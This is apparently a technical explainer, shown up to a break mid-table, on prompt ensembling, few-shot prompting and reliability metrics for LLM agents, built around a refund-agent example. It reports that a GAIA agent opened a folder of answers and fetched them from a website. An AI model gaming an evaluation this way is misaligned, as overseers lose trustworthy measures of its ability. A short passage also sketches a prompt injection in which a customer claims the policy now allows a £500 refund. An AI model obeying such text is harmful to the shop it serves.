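# Prompt Ensembling and Few-Shot Prompting for Reliable LLM Agents: Methods and Limits

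## What the two techniques are and which failures they address

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In an LLM agent, the model's output specifies an action, such as a database query or a message to a customer. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

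LLM agents answer customers, write code and manage records, but their performance is inconsistent. An agent may complete a task one day and fail the identical task the next, or fail it because someone reworded a sentence of the instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. Prompt ensembling and few-shot prompting are two inexpensive ways to address this problem. Prompt ensembling puts the same query to a model through several differently worded prompts and combines the answers. Few-shot prompting places a few solved tasks in the prompt before the new one. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone who can send text to a model can use both techniques.

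### A refund, step by step

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The prompt (all the text the model receives) contains the shop's refund policy, a list of tools the agent may call, and the customer's message. The model first generates reasoning that it needs the order record, then an action, which is a call to a look-up tool with the order number. The software runs the look-up and returns an observation: one kettle, £38, delivered nine days ago, paid by card. The policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, provided the customer confirms first, so the next action is a message asking her to confirm a refund of £38 to her card. After she agrees, the agent calls the refund tool, sends a closing message and stops.

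The kettle example is invented, but its set-up follows *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers using an orders database, a set of tools and a written policy. The alternation of thought, action and observation comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In that paper's notation, the agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, made up of the observations and actions so far, and draws its next action from a distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. A "thought" is generated text that counts as a special kind of action. Its only effect is to lengthen the context, since it changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation.

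Much of the trouble arises because whatever the model generates becomes input to later steps. If the model writes early on that the delivery was 39 days ago, refusing the refund is a sensible continuation. Yao and colleagues found a frequent failure in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

A run is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the ordered record of the run's thoughts, actions and observations. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs under identical conditions give the same result. Prompt robustness is how well performance holds up when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. The metric pass^k is the probability that all of k runs at the same task succeed, which is a much stricter measure than the average success rate. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has only a 43% chance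 of succeeding in all of eight runs.

### Few-shot prompting

The term "few-shot" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The paper compared three kinds of prompt: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), and an instruction with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% with zero-shot prompts, 68.0% with one-shot and 71.2% with few-shot. At least on that test, the first example raised accuracy more than all the others combined.

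Examples can help a model even though its weights don't change, partly because instructions leave things out. Brown and colleagues cite a request to make a table of world records for the 200m dash, which doesn't specify the table's format or contents. One finished table would show both. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) calls this specifying a task by demonstration, and recommends it when the output needs a bespoke format or when showing is easier than describing. It also warns that the model processes the examples as a whole, and may continue them as a sequence when the prompt's author meant them as separate cases. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

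For an agent, a worked example is usually a successful trajectory or part of one. The refund prompt might contain two earlier cases, each with its thoughts, tool calls and results, before the message about the kettle. Yao and colleagues built their prompts this way. People wrote six trajectories for one set of questions and three for another, and adding more didn't improve results. In a simulated text game and a simulated shopping site, prompts with one or two examples beat systems that other researchers had trained on thousands of task instances.

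### Prompt ensembling and its relatives

Prompt ensembles began as a way to find out what facts a model had stored. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that the answers of BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the right answer, second. Given "DirectX is created by", it ranked Microsoft narrowly first. A third wording, mined from Wikipedia, put Microsoft clearly ahead and left Intel out of the top five.

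A majority vote over those three prompts gives Microsoft, two to one. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities also gives Microsoft, at −2.07 against at best −2.18 for Intel. Over 41 types of fact, the hand-written prompts scored 31.1%, the best single prompts found by the paper's method scored 34.1%, and an ensemble scored 39.6%. The gain took little effort, but it did require facts with known answers to rank and weight the prompts.

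Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, a survey of the field, gave the technique its general form. Each prompt variant, a rewording or reformatting meant to keep the meaning, produces an answer or a probability for each possible answer. An aggregation rule then turns the several results into one. The simplest rule averages the probabilities over K variants:

$$P(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(z \mid f_i(x))$$

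where $x$ is the query, $f_i$ the $i$-th way of phrasing it and $z$ a candidate answer. Weighted averages and majority votes are the common alternatives. Liu and colleagues expected three benefits: different prompts have complementary strengths, nobody has to find the single best prompt, and performance becomes steadier.

Voting removes errors on which the prompts differ, but not shared errors, which several prompts or samples make together. Suppose three prompt variants each get a yes-or-no question wrong one time in five. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about one time in ten. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is still wrong one time in five, despite the expense of paying for three answers.

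People often confuse prompt ensembling with self-consistency, a method that *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced for reasoning problems. Self-consistency samples many answers to the same prompt, each with its own chain of reasoning, and takes the most common final answer. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The sampling has to be random, because 40 identical chains would be no use, and a program has to be able to check whether answers match. Because the prompt stays the same, any bias in its wording can affect every sample. If the wording of the refund policy biases the model towards refusing, all 40 samples share that bias, but prompt ensembling uses several rewordings, and at least one may avoid it.

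A third approach is to combine different models. Wang and colleagues call their method a "self-ensemble" to distinguish it from the usual practice of training several models and pooling their outputs. Separate models may well make more varied mistakes than one model under several prompts, but a team has to run them all. A team can also combine approaches, for example by drawing several samples from each of several prompts.

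### Seven sources of unpredictable behaviour

**Random sampling.** Most systems pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the picking is. The model gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and at temperature $T$ the probability of picking it is

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets it out. Say the refund agent has two possible next tokens, one beginning a refund and one beginning a refusal, and the refund scores one point higher. At temperature 1 the agent starts a refund 73% of the time, at temperature 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and as the temperature falls towards zero the refusal disappears. Voting over samples addresses this source directly, whether the samples come from one prompt or several. Worked examples help in another way, by raising the score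 of the right action so that fewer draws go wrong.

**Numerical differences in serving** can make an agent's output vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top token. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

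The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In language models, the order varies mainly because servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it determines how the processor splits up its long sums. Horace He showed that the same multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time, so the popular explanation that a graphics processor's cores finish in random order is mostly wrong for these models. Changes in batch size make the scores differ in their last digits, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change the top token when the two leading scores are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the fluctuation in token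 probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

Fixing the random seed does not remove this variation, because the seed controls only the sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes this distinction for agents in particular. Serving software whose sums do not depend on the batch does remove it. With such software, all 1,000 of He's texts were identical, though in a separate speed test a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 seconds in the faster of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an implementation in SGLang, a widely used serving program. A team that uses a model through a commercial API has no control over the serving software.

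Most such differences are harmless in a biography, but in an agent they can change which tool it calls, and everything after that call then has a different context. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of a coding agent and found that the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature zero, still within the first 1% of the trajectory. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and found low consistency of outcome throughout. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so some of their variation will have been ordinary sampling. Neither technique removes the rounding that causes flips, but a vote can overrule a flip as rare as eight in a thousand, and an example that makes a close choice less close should make flips rarer.

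Prompt ensembling exists to address models' sensitivity to the wording and format of a prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested changes that would not matter to a human reader: the punctuation after a label, capitalization, spacing, and whether options are numbered or lettered. The spread, defined as the gap between the best and worst accuracy across a set of formats, was up to 76 percentage points on a single task for LLaMA-2-13B. The median spread over 53 tasks, with ten random formats each, was 7.5 points, which is still more than many papers report as an advance. The spread remained substantial with larger models, more examples, or instruction tuning.

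They also could not identify a format that was good in general. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. A developer therefore cannot count on a prompt layout tuned for one model to work well for the next, which makes averaging over formats more attractive. The models in that study are old now. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models released up to mid-2026, report modest improvement in the newest ones, but they found that sensitivity to paraphrase still varies a great deal from model to model.

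Few-shot prompting adds another source of variation, the examples themselves. Liu and colleagues cite work in which changing the examples moved accuracy from near the best known result to near random guessing, and other work in which the order of the examples mattered. For agents, Yao and colleagues reported that their method, ReAct, was robust to the selection of prompts, while *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that it broke under changes as slight as synonyms in the examples. An ensemble can help if its prompts carry different examples, because a bad set then affects only one vote.

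**Changes in the environment.** The order database may time out, return its columns in a new order or rename a field. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats such faults as a separate dimension from repeated runs and reworded instructions. The separation makes sense because rewording the prompt doesn't fix a broken database, so every variant receives the same error message. A worked example that shows a failed look-up followed by a retry may help, though agents may need this help less than one would guess. Rabanser and colleagues found that most of the models they tested kept nearly all of their accuracy with faults injected at a rate of 20%, but they caution that their tests covered only some of the faults that agents meet in practice.

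An agent makes a **stable mistake** when it gets the same thing wrong every time. For example, if a policy counts 30 days from delivery but the agent always counts from the order date, it will wrongly refuse some customers. Voting across reworded prompts cannot help if every rewording leads to the same misreading, and it may do harm by making the wrong answer look well supported. A worked example may well correct the misreading because it can show the count starting from delivery. If the model misunderstands the task, an example is more likely to help than if it lacks the ability to do the task at all.

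Neither prompt ensembling nor few-shot prompting is designed to defend against hostile input. For example, a customer could write in the complaint box that the policy has changed and that the agent must now refund £500. Each prompt in an ensemble would contain that sentence, and few-shot examples of honest customers give the agent little guidance on handling a dishonest one.

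## Measuring how much an agent's behaviour varies

Before adding a prompt ensemble or worked examples, a developer needs to measure how much the agent's behaviour varies without them. This takes two sets of runs. In the first, the agent attempts each test task several times with nothing changed, which shows the variation from random sampling and numerical differences in serving. In the second, it attempts the same tasks under several paraphrases of the instructions, which adds the effect of wording. After adding the technique, the developer repeats both sets and compares the results.

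Someone also has to define failure beforehand. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and rests on evidence gathered under those conditions. Their definition covers bad processes as well as bad outcomes. If the refund agent pays the £38 before the customer has agreed, the database ends up in the right state, but the run still fails because the policy required her confirmation. They would count a run as a success if the agent lacks grounds for a decision and passes the case to a person.

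For every run, the developer should record the outcome, the ordered list of actions, and the tokens, money and time used. Two successful runs can take different routes, which makes auditing harder, and one can use many times the tokens, money or time of the other.

### Repeating the task unchanged

Two metrics summarise repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where attempts can be checked and a good one kept, such as writing code that has to pass tests. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed. It suits work such as handling refunds, where each customer gets a single attempt. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k in 2024 and reported that GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was under 25%.

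To estimate either metric, the developer runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes, $c$. For a single task,

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. The formula for pass^k gives the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs at a task has a pass^5 of 56/252, or 0.22.

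The formula needs at least $k$ runs. With only five runs, raising each task's observed success rate to the eighth power gives an estimate of pass^8 that is far too high. Suppose an agent has a 0.75 chance of success on every task, so that its true pass^8 is 0.10. By luck, it will succeed in all five runs on nearly a quarter of the tasks, and each of those tasks will count as 1 in the average. The resulting estimate is about 0.31.

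Rabanser and colleagues use a different summary, outcome consistency, which is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. Dividing this variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed and half fail.

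The average success rate does not show how consistently an agent solves each task. For example, a steady agent and an erratic agent could both succeed in 75% of their runs. The steady agent always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 0.75 and its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic agent has a 75% chance of solving each task on any run, so its pass^8 is 0.10 and its outcome consistency is 0.25, although its pass@8 is above 0.999.

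Voting cannot help the steady agent, which fails the same quarter of tasks every time, but a developer can identify those tasks and either write worked examples for them or send them to a person. For the erratic agent, which fails each task a quarter of the time, a majority of five independent attempts would be right about 90% of the time, provided there were some way to vote on whole attempts.

The two agents are also the extreme cases. For any agent with average success rate $a$, pass^k lies between $a^k$ and $a$, and outcome consistency is at least $(2a-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs therefore has a consistency of at least 0.64. Consistent failure scores the same as consistent success, so outcome consistency can only be interpreted alongside accuracy. For example, Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency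 of 0.761.

These scores also depend on the number of runs. A task on which the agent has an even chance should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because five results cannot split evenly and chance often makes the split more uneven than three to two. A developer should use the same number of runs before and after a change.

Older figures were calculated with a formula that has since been corrected. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard that accompanies the work of Rabanser and colleagues, describes the error in their preprint. The original formula used an estimate of variance meant for inferring a wider population from a small sample, which was too large by a factor of $K/(K-1)$ for $K$ runs. Every task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the software raised to 0. An agent that succeeded in four out of five runs of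 a task scored 0, as did one that succeeded in three out of five. Under the corrected formula they score 0.36 and 0.04.

### Actions and cost

Rabanser and colleagues compare trajectories in two ways. Distributional consistency compares how often each type of action occurs in each run. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs of runs, where the divergence measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. Sequence consistency compares the order of actions. It is 1 minus the average edit distance between runs, where the distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer list.

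Suppose one refund run goes look-up, message, refund, message, and another goes message, look-up, refund, message. Both runs contain the same proportion of each action, so distributional consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four actions, so sequence consistency is 0.5. The difference may be harmless, or the early message may have promised a refund before the agent had seen the order, and someone has to read the trajectories to find out which.

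For resource use, they divide the standard deviation of each resource across runs by its mean, then average these ratios over the resources. They apply $e^{-x}$ to the average, so identical use in every run scores 1. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is 0.61. Their appendix restricts this measure to successful runs, so that a run that gives up early is not mistaken for an efficient one.

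Rabanser and colleagues accept that low trajectory consistency isn't always a fault, since an agent that explores several routes may cope better with obstacles. They suggest leaving the measure out of the overall score when that flexibility is useful.

### Rewording the instructions

Prompt robustness is a ratio of two accuracies:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

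where $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy under the original instructions and $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ is accuracy under paraphrases. Unlike the spread, which compares the best and worst of a set of formats, it compares one original with an average over rewordings. For instance, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and a prompt robustness of 0.872, which means that accuracy under paraphrase was about 52.6%.

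The ratio can hide changes in individual tasks because gains and losses cancel out. If an agent solves 75 of 100 tasks under the original wording, then under a paraphrase fails 10 of those but solves 10 that it previously failed, it still solves 75. The ratio is still 1, even though the result changed for a fifth of the tasks. The agent isn't robust for the 10 customers who would have received their refunds under the original wording. Capping the ratio at 1 also hides improvements. If accuracy rises under a paraphrase, the ratio is again 1, when the useful finding is that the original instructions were badly written.

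So a developer should count flips in each direction, task by task. Even two unchanged runs of the erratic agent disagree on 37.5% of tasks (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), so the same rate of disagreement between the original wording and a paraphrase would not be evidence that the wording had an effect. The developer should measure how far the flip rate under paraphrase exceeds the rate between unchanged runs, which is one reason to collect the unchanged runs first.

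All of these measures require someone to know the right outcome. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose one that doesn't, for tasks where the model picks from $C$ fixed options. They put each item to the model under 30 rephrasings, find the proportion $p(y)$ of answers for each option $y$, and compute

$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C} \sum_{y} p(y) \ln p(y)$$

which they call sensitivity. It is 0 when every rephrasing gives the same answer and 1 when the answers divide evenly among the options. If 27 rephrasings of a refund request lead to "refund" and three to "refuse", sensitivity is 0.47. A team could compute this on yesterday's real requests without labelling any of them, at least for a single decision within a run.

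Their experiments used text classification and models that are now old, but they illustrate what the measure adds. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, giving Llama 3 one example per class cut its sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.048, and its F1 score, a measure close to accuracy, rose from 0.569 to 0.818. On a different test, sorting texts into 14 categories, the same change raised sensitivity slightly, from 0.018 to 0.030, and lowered the score from 0.948 to 0.827. Examples can make a model steadier or less steady, and a developer has to measure to find out which. (Errica and colleagues also use the word "consistency", but they mean agreement between different items of the same class.)

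### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to apply such measures to agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the oldest from early 2024, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which have exact answers that agents find by browsing the web, running code and handling files. They also used 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, excluding 24 in which other researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

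Besides the five unchanged runs, the team ran five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o. They also ran the tasks with injected faults and with altered tool formats, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was. The overall reliability score averages three parts: consistency (outcomes, trajectories and cost), robustness (faults, formats and paraphrases) and predictability, which depends on the agent's stated confidence. The score excludes the severity of failures because averaging would hide rare disasters.

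Their main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. According to the dashboard, each of the latest models added was noticeably more accurate than its predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The newest models it covers are those two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 had not yet been evaluated.

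Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google allows a closer look at one family of models.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
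| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Overall reliability on GAIA rose from 0.74 to 0.84 across releases of Google's models, a larger gain than "barely any" suggests. But about half of it came from predictability, which is harder to separate from accuracy than the paper implies. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always reports full confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy, so its score rises as it gets better at the tasks, even if it learns nothing about its own limits. Consistency rose only from 0.70 to 0.75 over the same releases. The separate measures are more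 useful than the overall score for judging a prompting technique.

Calibration, the match between an agent's average stated confidence and how often it succeeds, is noticeably better in recent models, and Claude models do especially well. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to the tasks an agent will get right, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. A team needs discrimination to send only the doubtful cases to a person.

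On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, prompt robustness scores range from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability scores only 0.77, so its accuracy falls from 68.5% to about 53% when the task is reworded. The second-ranked agent scores 0.96 and loses about three percentage points. Another agent scores 1.00 for prompt robustness but has the joint lowest outcome consistency, 0.58. Rewording the task doesn't lower its average accuracy, but it often gives different results when the same task is repeated unchanged, so measuring only one kind of variation would be misleading.

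Many larger models are less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more from run to run. This is plausible and fits the finding that agents usually choose similar types of action in each run but put them in a different order. Part of the pattern may also arise because an agent's accuracy limits how inconsistent it can be. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash (79.2%), but at 12.9% accuracy, consistency could not have fallen below 0.55. This limit doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent than the smaller 2.5 Flash on τ-bench, since Pro's higher accuracy gave it the higher minimum.

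On τ-bench, these differences are weak evidence for ranking the models. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%. Five runs of 26 tasks would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. Three runs would make 78, and 62 successes out of 78 does. The published scores therefore appear to come from three runs per task, whatever the protocol. On that reading, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 means that five of the 26 tasks had mixed results, compared with six for GPT-5.2 (0.795), seven for Claude 3 Haiku (0.761), eight for Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A ranking that depends on one or two tasks could easily change with a new set of tasks.

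GAIA has more tasks and supports firmer conclusions. On it, each model's consistency typically rose or fell steadily with difficulty. The team had expected tasks of medium difficulty to vary most, since agents should reliably solve easy ones and reliably fail hard ones. For most models, costs were less predictable on harder tasks, and Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions on them. Prompt robustness had no systematic relation to difficulty, so a developer can't assume that rewording the prompt is harmless on easy tasks.

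The paper lists several limitations of its study. It used one set of agent software per benchmark, and other software might give a different profile. Testing at temperature zero may also overstate the reliability of an agent that performs best at a higher temperature. Developers should measure an agent at the settings it will use in practice.

### A fair before-and-after test

Some tasks and paraphrases have to stay hidden from the developer. If an ensemble contains the same rewordings as the test, the test measures only how the agent handles wordings it already has, and customers will use others. The simplest solution is to split the paraphrases at the start, build the ensemble from one part and test on the other. A person should read all the paraphrases before the split. Shortening "within 30 days of delivery" to "within 30 days", for example, changes the policy, so a failure on that paraphrase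 isn't the agent's fault.

Worked examples raise a worse version of the same problem, because an example can contain the answer. In December 2025, the Princeton HAL team removed all results for an agent that used few-shot prompting from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, after finding that the agent's file of examples included tasks from the test. Answers can also leak in less obvious ways, and an agent that looks them up will be both accurate and consistent. When the dashboard's team audited their GAIA software, they found that the agent could open a folder containing the correct answers, and that in many cases it had gone straight to a website that hosts a copy of them.

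The comparison must also use the same number of model calls on both sides. An ensemble of five prompt variants makes five times as many calls as a single prompt, and some of its advantage may come from the extra calls. The right baseline is one prompt sampled five times with the same aggregation rule. If the ensemble does no better than that, the different wordings have added nothing. If a developer tried 50 variants and kept the best five for the ensemble, the baseline should use the best single prompt of the same 50. pass@5 is not a suitable substitute for this baseline, because it counts a task as solved if any of five runs succeeds, and in live use nobody knows which run that was.

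Worked examples add cost by making the input longer. Two example trajectories of 1,500 tokens each add 3,000 tokens to every model call, or 60,000 over a run of 20 calls. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill may rise by less than the token count suggests. The costs on Princeton HAL's leaderboard don't include this discount. A team should compare the techniques at the prices it will actually pay.

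The number of runs determines how tightly a developer can bound an agent's failure rate. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of no failures would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. In general, $n$ failure-free runs put the upper limit at roughly $3/n$. With 30 failure-free runs the limit is nearly 10%, and a single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

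Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they are not independent. Three hundred runs of one task support a claim about that task only, and thirty runs of each of ten tasks provide less evidence about how the agent will handle new customers than 300 independent tests would. If an agent is steady, meaning it gets the same result each time it repeats a task, repeats add no information about unseen tasks. With a true success rate of 80%, the margin of error on a steady agent's accuracy is about 15 percentage points either way for 26 tasks and about 6 points for 165, however many times each task runs. Repeated runs can measure an agent's consistency, but supporting a claim about new work requires more tasks.

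Pairing results by task makes a small before-and-after comparison more informative. Suppose a developer runs each task once without worked examples and once with them, and nine tasks go from failure to success while two go from success to failure. Tasks whose result stayed the same don't help show which version is better. If the examples made no difference, the 11 changed results would split at least this unevenly about 6.5% of the time, the same as 11 tosses of a fair coin. This is encouraging, but a careful developer would run more tasks before relying on it.

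The results apply only to the configuration that produced them. Pan and colleagues say that teams must record any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. Such changes include adding a variant to an ensemble or swapping one worked example for another.

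## Writing the prompt variants and combining their answers

Prompt ensembling is easiest to set up for a task with a single answer drawn from a few possibilities, such as deciding whether a policy allows a refund, because a program can compare the answers directly. An agent makes many such decisions during a run. The developer writes several variants of the prompt, checks that they mean the same thing, drops any that perform badly, and chooses a rule for combining the answers from the rest into one.

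### Ways to vary a prompt

The format is the safest thing to change, because changing it rarely alters the meaning. The refund policy, for instance, could appear as a numbered list in one variant and as a paragraph in another. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) assembled prompts from four parts: a label for the input (such as "text:" or "sentence:"), a phrase introducing the answer (such as "Topic:" or "This is about"), a separator between the two, and a separator between worked examples. A few options for each part gave them 216 formats for judging whether a film review was positive and 168 for each of three other classification tasks. A program can produce such variants in seconds.

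Paraphrasing rewrites the sentences themselves. A model can write dozens of paraphrases in one call, but many will be nearly identical. It helps to ask for different structures, such as one version that begins with the conditions for a refund and another that begins with the exceptions.

Changing the role means opening one variant with "You handle refunds for a shop" and another with "You audit refund decisions". This can easily change the task by accident. A model told it is a generous shop owner may well approve refunds the policy forbids.

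Variants can also contain different worked examples. Niimi (2025), in *Stable LLM Ensemble*, tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B rate 1,000 restaurant reviews from one to five stars. Each of five prompts contained a different example review with its rating, and the ensemble's answer was the median of the five ratings. In the best configuration, four of the prompts had accuracies between 66.1% and 75.6%, the fifth had 27.5%, and the ensemble had 76.2%. The ensemble rated only six more reviews correctly than the best single prompt, but nobody had to know which prompt was best or notice that one had failed.

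That result used a high temperature of 1.5 and a different random seed for each prompt, so some of the variety came from sampling. At a temperature of 0.8, the ensemble scored 71.4%, below its best member (73.5%) and just above its average member (70.7%).

### Checking, dropping and counting

Someone has to compare each paraphrase with the original, condition by condition. The refund policy has four conditions: the goods are damaged, the customer complains within 30 days, the days count from delivery, and the customer confirms before any money moves. A variant that says "make sure the customer knows about the refund" no longer requires confirmation. A model can first list the conditions it finds in each variant without seeing the original, and a person can then compare the lists. Test cases at the edges of the rules also help. If one variant approves a complaint made on day 31 and the others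 refuse it, that variant has probably lost the time limit.

The developer then runs every variant on cases with known answers, because a vote with equal weights works badly when some variants are much more accurate than others. Suppose one variant is right 90% of the time and four others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of the five is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the best variant alone.

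This test can find a variant that has failed, but it can't rank the good ones precisely. With 100 cases, the margin of error for a variant that is right 80% of the time is about eight percentage points either way. A variant like Niimi's, at 27.5%, would be obvious, but a difference between 80% and 83% would be well within that margin. A developer who picks the top five of 50 variants on such differences is mostly picking ones that scored well by chance.

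Bad variants are hard to spot without running them. Voronov and colleagues looked for labels or separators they could rule out in general and found none, and some of the best formats combined weak parts. Good formats also didn't carry over between models. They ranked 30 formats for each model and compared the top tens. Two top tens chosen at random would share three or four formats. Only a few pairs of models shared seven or more, and models from the same family did not reliably share more than others.

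Five variants is a sensible default, and an odd number prevents ties between two answers. Voronov and colleagues found that accuracy for most models peaked at four or five formats, and that adding more helped less. Smaller ensembles were unstable, since one bad format could make the result worse than a single prompt. Simple arithmetic also shows diminishing returns. If each variant is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, five 94% and seven 97%. Real variants share some errors, so the gains will run out sooner.

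### Rules for combining the answers

Averaging uses the formula for prompt ensembles given earlier and picks the answer with the highest average probability. Voting ignores the probabilities and counts only each variant's top answer. With $N$ variants, where $\hat{y}_i$ is the top answer of the $i$-th, the result is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when variant $i$ chose $y$ and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary vote, every weight $w_i$ is the same, and the most common answer wins. In a weighted vote, better variants get larger weights.

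Suppose a customer writes 28 days after delivery to say that her kettle arrived cracked. The policy allows a refund, and five variants of the prompt give these invented results:

| Variant | What differs | Probability of "refund" | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original wording | 0.62 | Refund |
| 2 | Policy as a numbered list | 0.58 | Refund |
| 3 | Policy paraphrased | 0.60 | Refund |
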